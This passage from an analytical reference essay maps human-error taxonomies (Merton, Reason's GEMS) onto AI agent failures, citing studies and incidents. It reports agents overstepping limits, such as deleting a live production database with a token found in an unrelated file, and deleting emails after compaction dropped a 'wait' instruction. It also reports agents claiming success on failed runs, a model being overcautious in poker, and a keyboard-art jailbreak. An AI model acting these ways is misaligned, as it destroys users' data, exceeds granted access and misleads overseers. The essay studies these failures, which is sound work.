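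The order of the questions can hide part of a failure. Reason's 1990 definitions, which the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* quotes, allow one act to be both a slip and a mistake. A failure in execution is a slip or lapse even if the plan was also inadequate, and a failure in planning is a mistake whether or not the actions went to plan. The agent might wrongly decide to delete one spreadsheet because of its name and then delete a different one because of a faulty call. An investigator who stops at the first "no" would record the slip and miss the bad plan. If an engineer then fixed only the faulty calls, the agent would still choose the wrong files and delete them.

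Mistakes are also harder to notice. Norman points out that people detect a slip by comparing what happened with what they intended. When the plan itself is wrong, the action matches the intention, so this comparison does not reveal the error. Reason, as Darby quotes him, adds that even after people detect a mistake, they may disagree about whether it was one, because the ideal plan is not always obvious.

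### Why Reason divided mistakes in two

A simple division between slips and mistakes did not work well for some nuclear accidents. King Saud University's *Performance Levels and Error Types* (2012), a set of lecture slides on Reason's model, gives several examples. At the Davis-Besse plant in 1985, an operator who wanted to start a safety system pressed the wrong two buttons, which was a slip. At the Ginna plant in 1982, operators repeatedly opened and shut a relief valve to lower the pressure, and the valve stuck open the fourth time. This was a mistake, because the operators did what they intended but their strategy was wrong.

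The operators' error at Three Mile Island had features of both a mistake and a slip. A relief valve had stuck open, but the control panel showed only that its switch was set to "closed", and the operators concluded that the valve was shut. They acted on a wrong diagnosis, as in a mistake, but they reached it by applying a rule that had worked before and did not fit this emergency. This resembles a slip in which a driver on a familiar road follows a habit at the wrong time.

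Reason solved this problem by using Rasmussen's levels to divide mistakes into two types. His Generic Error-Modelling System (GEMS) places slips and lapses at the skill level, rule-based mistakes at the rule level and knowledge-based mistakes at the knowledge level. Under GEMS, the error at Three Mile Island is classified as a rule-based mistake.

GEMS also describes the order in which people move between levels. They do routine work with occasional checks on their progress. They make slips before they notice a problem, often because they missed a check or made one at the wrong moment. Once they notice a problem, they look for a familiar pattern and apply the rule that goes with it. They turn to slower reasoning only when the rules keep failing. People make more errors in total at the skill and rule levels, but the chance of error on any given occasion is much higher at the knowledge level.

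One accident can include errors of different types. At the Oyster Creek plant in 1979, an operator who meant to close two valves closed two others as well, which shut off natural circulation to the reactor core. The crew then read the water level in the outer part of the vessel and assumed that the level around the core was the same. It usually was, but the closed valves had made the two levels differ. An alarm sounded three minutes into the event, but nobody discovered the error until half an hour later. The slip caused a normally reliable rule to fail, so a single label for the accident would not cover both errors.

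### Typical errors at each level

Reason estimates that strong habit intrusions, in which someone carries out a familiar routine instead of what they intended, make up about 40% of absent-minded slips at the skill level. In 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route that he normally drove in a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck and killed six people. He told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker. Such slips are most likely in familiar surroundings when the plan or the conditions have changed and the person's attention is elsewhere.

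Lapses can affect all or part of an intention. A person may remember only that they should be doing something, or they may carry out the rest of a plan but forget to post a letter. Reason argues that omissions are the most common type of error because they can arise at any stage. A person may fail to plan a step, forget it before it is due, leave it out while acting, or fail to notice that it is missing.

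People make rule-based mistakes in three ways. They may misapply a good rule, as when a doctor in a flu epidemic assumes that a feverish child has flu and misses meningitis. They may apply a bad rule. Before the Clapham rail disaster, a technician rewiring a signal box had a habit of bending old wires back instead of removing them. Or they may fail to apply a good rule, such as a standard operating procedure. This failure can be an error or a deliberate violation.

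Knowledge-based mistakes take more varied forms because people have to improvise without a ready-made solution. Reason says that several biases shape both kinds of mistake. People tend to favour answers that resemble the most noticeable features of the problem or that they have often used before. They can keep only a few things in mind at once and avoid effortful reasoning even when the problem requires it.

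Reason gives four examples from medicine. A physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip. A nurse who gives a dose late has a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney problems makes a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who leaves the dose unchanged because they don't realise that kidney patients need an adjustment makes a knowledge-based mistake.

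These labels depend on facts that the prescription or the patient's chart might not show. The 5-milligram prescription is a slip only if the physician meant to write 0.5. A physician who believed 5 was the correct dose would have written the same prescription and made a mistake. The nurse had a lapse only if they forgot the dose, but a nurse with too many patients could be late without forgetting anything.

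The junior doctor is a difficult case for GEMS. According to King Saud University's slides, people make rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes only after becoming aware of a problem, but this doctor may have thought the prescription was routine. An investigator could also call the error a failure to apply a good rule, since a rule for such patients exists. The knowledge-based label makes more sense if investigators classify errors by the rules the person had learned rather than the rules the hospital had.

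### Violations

The three questions don't identify people who break a rule on purpose. Reason became interested in such violations after the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, which he discusses in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the next chapter of *The Human Contribution*. The people who planned the test made mistakes, and an operator's slip reduced the reactor's power too far. The operators then deliberately departed from safety procedures so that the test could continue. They did what they meant to do, so this was not a slip, and calling it only a mistake would hide that they broke the rules on purpose.

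In Reason's sense, a violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually by someone who doesn't intend the harm that sometimes follows. Some violations are routine shortcuts, such as cutting across the grass in a park. People also break rules for excitement, as when sailors steer close to another ship to show off their skill. Others break rules in a rare emergency, as when a pipeline inspector sees a colleague collapse in a gas-filled pit and jumps in, despite being trained to stay out and radio for help.

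Other violations are situational, meaning the job can't be done without breaking the rules. British Rail prohibited shunters, who coupled wagons, from standing between wagons that an engine was pushing together. Sometimes the shackle was too short to connect the wagons unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only when the wagons met. The shunter then had to break the rule to do the job, and every year some shunters were crushed to death. The programming tasks that Ozer and Nti gave to AI agents created a similar conflict between the rules and the job.

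Reason separates violations from errors partly because they have different origins. Errors arise when a person lacks something they need, such as attention, memory or information. Violations can arise from too many rules. After each accident, an organisation tends to prohibit whatever contributed to it, until the rules forbid actions that the work still requires. A reminder may help someone who forgets a step, but it wouldn't help a shunter who has to break a rule because the shackle is too short.

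Research on people gives some support to the separation. Reason reports that error rates change little with age or gender, whereas young men are the most likely to break rules. In *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement*, Parker, Reason and colleagues (1995) surveyed more than 1,600 drivers and found the same three types of bad driving as an earlier study: lapses, errors and violations.

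Reason also describes a test of two explanations for violations among 182 operators on a North Sea platform. The first combined four factors: whether the workers expected to break rules, whether they had an opportunity, how competent they felt and how well the work was planned. These factors accounted for 64% of the variation in rule-breaking. The second explanation, supervision and punishment, accounted for 20%, and adding it raised the total only to 67%.

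It can still be hard to decide whether an act was a violation. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, called this an oversight, but his 2008 chapter refers to the crew's violations. The case is hard to classify partly because several people were involved. The captain, for example, assumed the doors were shut because nobody had told him otherwise, and he had no direct way to check.

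A broken rule is therefore not enough to establish a violation. When researchers asked petrochemical workers why they didn't follow procedures, some gave reasons that implied a deliberate choice, such as preferring to rely on their own skills, but another reason was that people didn't know the procedure existed. To classify an agent's failure as a violation, an investigator would need evidence that the rule was in the context window when the agent acted, and preferably that the agent's reasoning referred to it.

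Breaking a rule is sometimes the right choice. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the emergency procedure told workers to gather in the accommodation area. Most of those who obeyed died there. Some divers ignored the instruction, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and survived. Reason calls the divers' action a correct violation and the other workers' action mistaken compliance.

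### Where the two schemes meet

Merton says error can enter an action at four points: appraisal, inference, choice and execution. Reason also describes four stages, in which people form a plan, store the intention until they need it, carry it out and monitor their progress. Merton divides the thinking before an action more finely than Reason does, but divides what comes after that thinking less finely.

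Merton lists four points at which error can occur. Execution corresponds to slips and lapses, and the other three correspond to mistakes. Most of the human-error scheme therefore subdivides Merton's single category of error. For example, it separates an agent that chooses the right file but gives the wrong name from an agent that chooses the wrong file.

The match is weaker when someone misreads a situation, which Merton treats as an error of appraisal. When a train driver sees a red signal as green because it is usually green there, Reason classifies the error as a slip of recognition. Norman classifies mode errors as slips too. The operators at Three Mile Island also misread their situation, but under GEMS their error is a rule-based mistake. The difference seems to be that the train driver misperceived the signal, while the operators saw the panel correctly but drew the wrong conclusion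 from it.

Habit, Merton's main example of error, can also cause both slips and mistakes. Norman made a slip when he meant to go to the fish shop but followed his usual route. The doctor in the flu epidemic made a mistake, because the doctor meant to treat the child for flu. Merton would attribute both errors to habit.

Knowledge-based mistakes cover more than Merton's category of error. The junior doctor did not know that kidney patients need an adjusted dose, and Merton would probably attribute the result to ignorance. If the doctor had known this but miscalculated the effect on the patient, Merton would attribute the result to error. Both could count as knowledge-based mistakes under GEMS, so Merton's scheme is finer here.

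The correspondences in this table are this reference's own.

| Merton's source | Nearest human-error category | Limits of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Knowledge-based mistake | Someone who lacks a fact may also misapply a familiar rule |
| Chance, within ignorance | None | Reason's definition of error excludes chance |
| Error in appraisal | Rule-based or knowledge-based mistake | Some misperceptions are slips |
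| Error in inference | Rule-based or knowledge-based mistake | GEMS has no separate type for forecasts |
| Error in choice of action | Rule-based or knowledge-based mistake | A deliberate breach of a rule is a violation |
| Error in execution | Slip or lapse | Merton has no separate heading for forgetting |
| Immediacy of interest | Some violations | A violation requires a rule |
| Basic values | Some mistaken compliance | People may also obey a bad rule out of habit |
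| Self-defeating prediction | None | It explains why a forecast failed |

### What each scheme leaves out

Merton's categories don't cover harmless errors, because his subject is unforeseen results. If the charity's agent tries to delete the wrong file and the system blocks the deletion because a colleague has the file open, the agent has made a slip but the file is unaffected. Reason calls such events free lessons, because they could have had a bad outcome in other circumstances. They are very common. In his 1990 article, he writes that very few unsafe acts result in damage or injury.

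The human-error scheme can include these events because it doesn't sort errors by their results. Reason warns that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume that a disaster must have had an equally serious error behind it. Someone who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster makes the same type of slip as someone who operates the wrong control in a nuclear plant.

Violations cover some of the foreseen harms that Merton's sources can't explain, but an act is a violation if it breaks a rule, whether or not the person foresaw the result. The Chernobyl operators, for example, broke rules without foreseeing an explosion. Neither scheme covers De Zwart's doctor, who foresees and accepts a drug's side effects but breaks no rule and, if the drug works, makes no error.

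The human-error scheme leaves out chance, which Merton's list includes. Reason defines an error as a failure of planned activity to reach its goal that is not due to "some chance agency". A pedestrian hit by falling space debris has failed to cross the street but has not made an error. Similarly, a golfer whose bad shot bounces off a tree onto the green has not played correctly.

A faulty tool is harder to classify. If the charity's comparison tool reads only the first sheet and wrongly reports two spreadsheets as identical, the failure isn't due to chance, and the agent's plan was reasonable. Going by his 1990 article, Reason would call the defect a latent failure, meaning an earlier decision or action whose effects stay hidden until something else triggers them. He cites an analysis of 180 reports from nuclear plants that identified 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8%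 of these, and most of the others came from maintenance or from decisions by managers. An investigator who asks only whether the agent made a slip or a mistake could therefore miss most of what went wrong.

Reason's human-error scheme does little to explain why someone did not consider further consequences. Suppose two agents each delete the only recordings of the trustees' meetings. One considers only file sizes, and the other considers only a rule that seems to require the deletion. Merton would attribute the first deletion to immediacy of interest and the second to basic values. Reason would classify both as mistakes, because each agent acted as planned but the plan was inadequate. The biases he describes are general limits on thinking. His research on violations does consider motives, such as saving time or meeting a deadline, but neither agent broke a rule.

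## Does an AI agent have skill, rule and knowledge levels?

Norman, Rasmussen and Reason developed their categories by studying people and explained human errors by attention, habit and memory. An AI agent may have nothing that corresponds to these. If so, words such as "slip" and "lapse" might describe how its failures look without explaining them.

### The objection from psychology

In people, the levels differ in how much attention, practice and effort they involve. Rasmussen links them to the stages of learning a skill, from thinking about each step to doing it automatically. A task can therefore move from the knowledge level to the skill level as someone practises it.

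Slips depend on this arrangement, because a practised routine can continue while the person thinks about something else. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason writes that an interruption can capture a person's "limited attentional resource" at a critical moment, and that fatigue, fear, heat and noise make errors more likely.

A language model doesn't have separate skill, rule and knowledge levels. It produces text in small pieces called tokens, and the same network computes each one, whether it belongs to a file name, a quoted rule or a plan for an unfamiliar problem. The network's weights normally stay fixed during a run, so repeating a task doesn't train it into a routine. The model also doesn't get tired. Calling an agent's error a "skill-based slip" would therefore imply a false explanation and suggest remedies, such as shorter shifts, that make no sense for an agent.

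Rasmussen's own standard makes the objection harder to dismiss. He argues that a computer program that imitates human problem solving isn't a theory of human thought unless it also reproduces the limits and errors of that thought, so successful performance doesn't validate it. By that standard, an agent that can do an office worker's job doesn't necessarily have an office worker's levels of control, and we have to examine its failures to find out whether it does.

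### Levels defined by what governs the action

The reply to the objection also starts with Rasmussen, who sums up the levels as "different uses of the information available". People respond directly to signals, such as the mercury in a thermometer. They use signs, such as a red traffic light, to call up a stored response, and they reason with symbols, such as an error log. Surfing Complexity gives these three examples. This version of the distinction doesn't depend on attention or effort, so an investigator can apply it to an agent by asking what governed the action.

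| Level | In a person | In an agent | Example from the charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | A practised routine | A familiar pattern, produced without written reasoning | The agent copies a file name into a delete command |
| Rule | A stored rule for a familiar situation | An explicit instruction or stated rule | The agent skips a file because the manager said to leave the auditors' files alone |
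| Knowledge | Reasoning about an unfamiliar situation | A plan worked out for a new case | The agent finds files in an unknown format and devises a way to compare them |

Ezell and colleagues take a similar position. They use "cognitive errors" as a heading for observable flaws in an agent's behaviour and say they don't assume that agents have human-like cognition.

The table is useful only if agents fail differently at different levels, and there is some evidence that they do. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of five-letter words, each with a number. Each turn named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models therefore had both the plan and the knowledge they needed. Without written reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the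 best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its attempts.

The researchers then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals a model saw, the more errors it made at turn 100, and this was true even of very large models. When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning first, the effect disappeared, even if every earlier answer was wrong. So written reasoning changes which errors a model makes as well as how many, which gives some support to the first row of the table. The experiment also supports part of the objection, because people usually improve as they repeat a task, but these models got worse.

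Under the new definition, an investigator who looks only for stated rules would wrongly place an action at the skill level if the agent was following a rule that it learned in training but never stated. Rasmussen could at least ask people which rule they were following.

### Slips: a wrong call under a correct plan

Several recent studies count faulty tool calls. At the hardest level of *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 left out a required value about 0.3 times per task, GPT-5.4 about 1.1 times and MiniMax-M2 13.4 times. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) found that wrong values were mainly a problem for lightweight models, while the most common failure overall was calling tools in the wrong order.

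We can't tell from these counts how many of the errors were slips. A model might leave out a value because it misunderstood the tool, which would be a mistake. To identify a slip, the investigator needs a written record of the agent's decision alongside the call.

People often notice their own slips because the result doesn't match what they intended. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested something close to this by secretly changing one value in an agent's first tool call. Of 516 answers that were correct without the change, 286 became wrong with it. In 157 of those cases, the agent never repeated the call with the correct value. This was a hard test, though, because in nearly all of the 157 the agent had written the correct value itself, and only a strange result could have alerted it.

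Such changes also happen by accident. A command passes through several programs between the model and the computer, and any of them can alter it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 commands from ordinary work sessions on Windows. The Bash tool in Anthropic's Claude Code altered 12.0% of commands that carried code, escape sequences or long text. When it merged pairs of backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error 80.7% of the time. Claude Code altered no commands in the Linux tests.

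An investigator who reads only the trace can easily blame the model for this. The researchers had an AI judge read the traces of 102 failures that had produced error messages. It blamed the model for 97 of them, but in the reference labels, which were based on human annotation and execution evidence, 56 were attributed to the path between the model and the program. Reason wouldn't call it a slip if someone pressed the right key and the keyboard produced the wrong letter. For an agent, then, the investigator has to compare the decision with the call, and the call with what the computer ran.

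### Lapses: an instruction lost from the context window

Lapses have a closer counterpart in compaction. When an agent's context window is nearly full, many harnesses have a model summarise the work so far and then replace the earlier text with the summary.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary did not include the instruction to wait.

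But the instruction was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries, so most sessions that lost it ended without an unauthorised deletion. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Those 13 were not lapses in this sense, because the instruction was in the model's context.

Other experiments show that losing the rule matters more than shortening the text. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents broke the user's restrictions in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them and in none when the summary kept them. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) removed a company policy from a summary, and the model GLM-5.1 broke the policy 60% of the time. When Chen restored the policy to the same summary, the model never broke it.

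Chen also found that one model can break rules because a different model left them out of a summary. GLM broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from summaries by a DeepSeek model. In a human lapse, the same person forgets an intention and fails to carry it out. GLM's failures with DeepSeek's summaries are more like those of a nurse who starts a shift with an incomplete handover note.

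Another difference is that Reason's lapses often follow a delay or an interruption, whereas what compaction drops seems to depend on content. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied 269 instructions that users had given in real coding sessions. The next summary dropped 19% of them overall. It dropped only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and an agent can continue without a prohibition.

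In a separate test with three rules against cheating, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, although the prompt included an instruction to keep such constraints. The losses built up because each new summary drew on an earlier one that had already lost rules. Still, a missing rule doesn't prove a lapse. In these runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so forgetting can't explain why it started.

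### Rule-based mistakes: the poker study

Many agents use stored rules called skills, which are files of instructions that the harness loads for a particular kind of task. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) points out that a skill can mislead an agent when the skill's assumptions don't fit the task. Reason calls this misapplying a good rule. *Beyond Instruction Following* (2024) had already separated models that picked the wrong rule from models that picked the right one but applied it incorrectly.

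In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) measured the second problem in detail by having language models play Texas Hold'em poker against one another. Poker is useful here because a program can calculate a reference move for every decision from two numbers, equity and pot odds. Equity is the player's chance of winning the hand, which the program estimated from 500 random simulations. Pot odds are the chips a player must add to stay in, divided by the pot after adding them. If a player must add 10 chips to a pot of 50, the pot odds are 10/60, or about 0.167, and the player needs at least that chance of winning to break even.

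The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call, which means matching the current bet. This is a simple reference rule and not an optimal way to play.

In the main diagnostic test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 played all four seats for 150 hands. For each decision, it had to write down its estimate of its equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision, and then submit a move. This allowed Wang to distinguish three failures:

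- The input was wrong if the stated equity differed from the simulated value by more than 0.15.
- Haiku misapplied the rule if its inputs were about right and it stated the rule correctly, but its decision didn't follow.
- Execution was faulty if the submitted move contradicted the stated decision.

Faulty execution, the nearest thing to a slip, occurred in only 0.7% of Haiku's decisions and 1.4% of those by DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason before answering. When Wang used a program that guessed the decision from phrases in Haiku's free-form reasoning, the apparent rate was 26.4%. The reasoning often mentioned several possible moves, and the program picked the wrong one. An investigator who infers an agent's intention from free-form reasoning could therefore find many slips that never happened.

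Haiku chose the reference move in 62.1% of the 1,928 decisions for which it had completed all the lines. The other 731 decisions were errors, and Wang could analyse 653 of them. Wrong inputs accounted for 37.8% of those 653, misapplied rules for 33.4%, and borderline cases, where the numbers were close to a threshold, for 28.8%.

In one misapplication, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It restated the rule, which required a raise, but then called, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength". Of the 218 misapplications, 99.5% were overcautious like this one. Most were not borderline, since the stated equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising.

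Wang reasonably argues that if Haiku simply couldn't compare the numbers, it would have erred in both directions, but the rule probably accounts for some of the imbalance. When a player can stay in for free, the pot odds are zero, and the rule requires a raise with any equity above 0.05. Every departure from a required raise is cautious, so a player has few chances to be too bold when the rule often requires raises.

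Wang then gave some Haiku players an extra instruction to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about hand quality. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference move rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Haiku could evidently apply the rule in many cases where it otherwise didn't. Of the remaining misapplications, 96.4% were still cautious.

The result doesn't apply equally to every model. Misapplied rules made up only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's 466 analysable errors, while wrong inputs made up 51.5%.

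### Were the misapplications slips or mistakes?

The 218 misapplications count as mistakes under Reason's questions about intention, because Haiku carried out its decision to call and the fault was in the decision itself.

They could be slips only if we treat the rule as Haiku's intention. Haiku's stated decision is much better evidence of its intention than the written rule, because the decision almost always matched the move. Haiku did write down the rule and then do something more cautious, a little like Norman setting out for the fish shop and driving straight home, and a firmer reminder halved the problem, as it might for a person whose attention had wandered. But the prompt had told Haiku to write out the rule in those exact words, so writing it is weak evidence that Haiku had adopted it as a plan.

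The failure could also be a violation, since Haiku had the rule in front of it and did not follow it. It might even have had good reason, because raising with a weak hand against several opponents is often bad poker. But it is hard to show that Haiku broke the rule deliberately, because its explanation came after the decision and may be a justification that played no part in it.

"Rule-based mistake" is therefore the best label, but the case shows a weakness in defining levels by what governs the action, because the rule was present but did not govern what Haiku did. To place such a case at the rule level, the investigator has to ask which rule should have governed the action. Reason does this when he counts failing to apply a good rule as a rule-based mistake.

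### Knowledge-based mistakes: a wrong picture of the environment

The evidence is thinnest at the knowledge level. *TRAIL* (2025), a scheme for labelling errors in agents' traces, has a category for agents that misunderstand what a tool does or invent its output. Misunderstanding a tool is a plausible counterpart to a knowledge-based mistake, but inventing its output might have other causes. No one seems to have measured in 2025 or 2026 how often agents fail specifically because they reason from a wrong understanding of an unfamiliar environment.

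The wrong inputs in Wang's poker study come closest to knowledge-level errors, because the program could check the agent's view of its situation against an independent estimate. But poker is familiar to a language model, and a bad estimate of equity might come from a familiar rule of thumb, which would make it a rule-level error.

Yang and colleagues give a clearer example, though not a rate for agents in general. They asked 13 models to save a code change with a description containing quotation marks. Every model wrote a correct command, but it was altered before it reached the program it was meant for. Only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended description, and in 19 the agent reported success even though the run had failed. In another task, the altered command produced an error message that referred to the agent's own text, and the agents started to rewrite a command that had been correct.

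These agents were wrong about their environment: they assumed that the computer had received what they wrote. The knowledge-based label is open to dispute, because an agent that rewrites a command after an error message is following a rule that usually works, much as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they trusted the control panel. Under GEMS, that would be a rule-based mistake.

### Do AI mistakes differ in kind?

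In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that language models and people make errors in different patterns. They observe that human errors tend to cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge and increase with tiredness or distraction, and that people who are out of their depth often say they don't know. Language models, they argue, make errors at seemingly random points across all subjects and are just as confident when they are wrong. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats.

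Models, like people, respond to the wording of a question, favour familiar answers and may lose track of the middle of a long document. Some tricks that make models break their rules, such as pretending to be someone else, also work on people. Others wouldn't fool a person. In one case, a model answered dangerous questions when the words were drawn with keyboard symbols.

Later measurements of agents count against the claim that their errors are random. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, errors led to more errors. Summaries omitted prohibitions far more often than features, and nearly all of Haiku's misapplications went in the same direction. These patterns are regular, even if they differ from the human ones. The claim about confidence holds up better. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs as completed, although in many of these the computer may have given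 them no sign of a problem.

If Schneier and Sanders are even partly right, a borrowed taxonomy can supply labels for agents' failures but not the expectations that go with those labels. After a nurse's lapse, a hospital might look for interruptions or a heavy workload, whereas an engineer investigating an agent's lapse should look at what the summary left out. Each label would need evidence from agents about when the failure occurs and what reduces it. The taxonomy would also need categories for failures with no human counterpart. An investigator could call the response to the drawn words a failure to recognise a familiar situation, but that label would not explain why the drawing worked.

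In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a different reason for not borrowing the human-error scheme. They note that it locates failure in the structure of a person's action, whereas they wanted to classify what went wrong between an agent and the people around it. From 695 incidents they developed 12 types of failure, all of which occurred both when users took part in each step and when agents worked largely alone. The two settings differed in how far the harm spread and whether anyone could stop or undo it. Their objection to the scheme would hold even if agents had human psychology, because the scheme puts a slip that a user catches at an approval prompt in the same category as one that has already affected strangers.

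## How do the two schemes sort the same real incidents?

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Both PocketOS and the company that hosted its data published accounts, so outsiders know more about this deletion than about most agent failures. Even so, each scheme allows several ways to classify it.

Deletions are a minority of what users complain about. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports from users of AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions, and rated only 3.4% as severe. A report can have more than one label. The PocketOS incident would presumably get both of these, but neither would explain why the agent acted as it did.

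### What happened at PocketOS

The company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the fullest account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it came across login details that did not match. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

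To do that, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that lets a program act on someone's account. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and, Crane says, did not know it could also delete data. The agent sent Railway one request, and Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held production data, the live records that customers depended on. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people who came to collect cars.

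Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, printing the same request and confirming that the agent found the token on the customer's machine and that the token gave access to the whole account. Crane wrote that the backups were gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume, and that the newest remaining copy was three months old. Abdelwahab says the request made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site. Railway later recovered the data. The disagreement about backups affects how much harm the deletion did, but not what kind of error it was.

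The request is therefore well established, but the reasoning behind it is not. Railway could see what the agent sent but presumably not what the model had written beforehand. So Abdelwahab is probably retelling Crane's account in writing that the agent considered deletion a reasonable step. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Railway had commented publicly by the time the data was restored, but Cursor and Anthropic had not.

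When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed that only staging would be affected, without checking whether staging and production shared the volume's ID or reading Railway's documentation. It also quoted some of its rules and said it had broken every one. Such a confession may not be good evidence, but an investigator can use it to decide what to look for.

### PocketOS under Merton's scheme

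Ignorance fits the agent's action if nothing the agent had read connected the volume to production. It fits Crane's own action even better, because we know which fact was missing. PocketOS stored a token without knowing what it could do, and Crane says Railway's token page gave no warning. Storing the token was also a purposive action with an unanticipated consequence.

Merton's category of error fits if the agent had the relevant facts or could easily have got them. The agent could have looked up the volume or read a page of documentation, and the request could not be undone. The guess also looks like an error of inference, since the agent seems to have reasoned that because its task was in staging, the deletion would affect only staging.

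Immediacy of interest fits if the agent was so intent on fixing the login problem that it never considered what else the volume might hold. Its search for a token suggests that it was, because when it lacked the access its plan required, it looked through unrelated files instead of stopping to ask.

Whether the failure is error or immediacy depends on when the model made the guess. If its reasoning included "this will affect only staging" before it sent the request, it considered the wider effect and got it wrong, which is error. If the guess first appeared in its answer to Crane, the model may never have considered the wider effect, which would be immediacy. An investigator would need the reasoning trace from before the request to find out.

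### PocketOS under the human-error scheme

Neither account suggests a slip. It would have been a slip if the agent had chosen one volume and then named another in the request, but in its statement the agent treats the deletion as intended.

The most natural label is a knowledge-based mistake. The agent apparently had no ready rule for the mismatched login details, so it worked out a plan based on a wrong picture of how Railway's volumes and environments fit together. Abdelwahab similarly writes that agents often don't know the difference between production and staging or have a wrong model of it.

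The agent's error could also be a rule-based mistake. Programmers often repair a broken test environment by deleting and rebuilding it, which is a good rule as long as they are sure they are deleting only the test environment. If the agent was following this rule, its error resembles that of the operators at Three Mile Island.

Crane treats the deletion as a violation, and so does the agent in its own statement. The argument for this label is weaker than it seems, because the rule the agent quoted forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and a request to delete a volume at Railway is not a git command. The agent extended the rule by comparison, writing that deleting a volume was far worse than one of the rule's examples. A sensible colleague would probably read the rule the same way, but the deletion was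 a violation only if the agent read it that way before acting.

The agent's statement also begins with a rule against guessing. It's hard to break that rule on purpose, because people who are guessing often think they know.

Taking the token was a separate act and needs its own label. It is also hard to call a violation, because Crane quotes no rule against using a token from another file. Most employees, though, would know not to use a key they had found in somebody else's drawer.

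The table gives six things that the model might have written before it sent the request, with the labels that would follow from each.

| What the trace might show before the request | Merton | Human-error scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that connected the volume to production | Ignorance | Knowledge-based mistake |
| A sign that the volume served production, and a wrong inference that only staging would change | Error | Knowledge-based mistake |
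| A usual repair for test environments, applied without a check | Error, through habit | Rule-based mistake |
| Reasoning about the login problem only | Immediacy of interest | Rule-based or knowledge-based mistake |
| A different volume from the one in the request | Error, in execution | Slip |
| A remark that the rule against destructive commands applied, followed by the request | No heading for the breach itself | Violation |

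For now, Merton's "error" and Reason's "knowledge-based mistake" are the best labels, because they require the fewest assumptions beyond what the agent said. Neither label covers Railway's part in the deletion. Railway's dashboard already delayed the same deletion by 48 hours, but its API, which programs use, carried it out immediately. In Reason's terms, this difference was a latent failure that had no effect until someone sent the wrong request.

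### A comparison that erased a database

In July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal website. The Russian article *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) brought the story to a wider audience. The account comes from one developer, and no company has confirmed it, whereas Railway confirmed Crane's. But it is useful here because it is unusually precise about the command.

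The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure and stores changes to it as a series of steps called migrations. To work out what structure the migrations produce, Prisma empties a disposable "shadow" database and replays them there. The agent ran a Prisma command that compares two structures and gave the live database's address as the shadow database.

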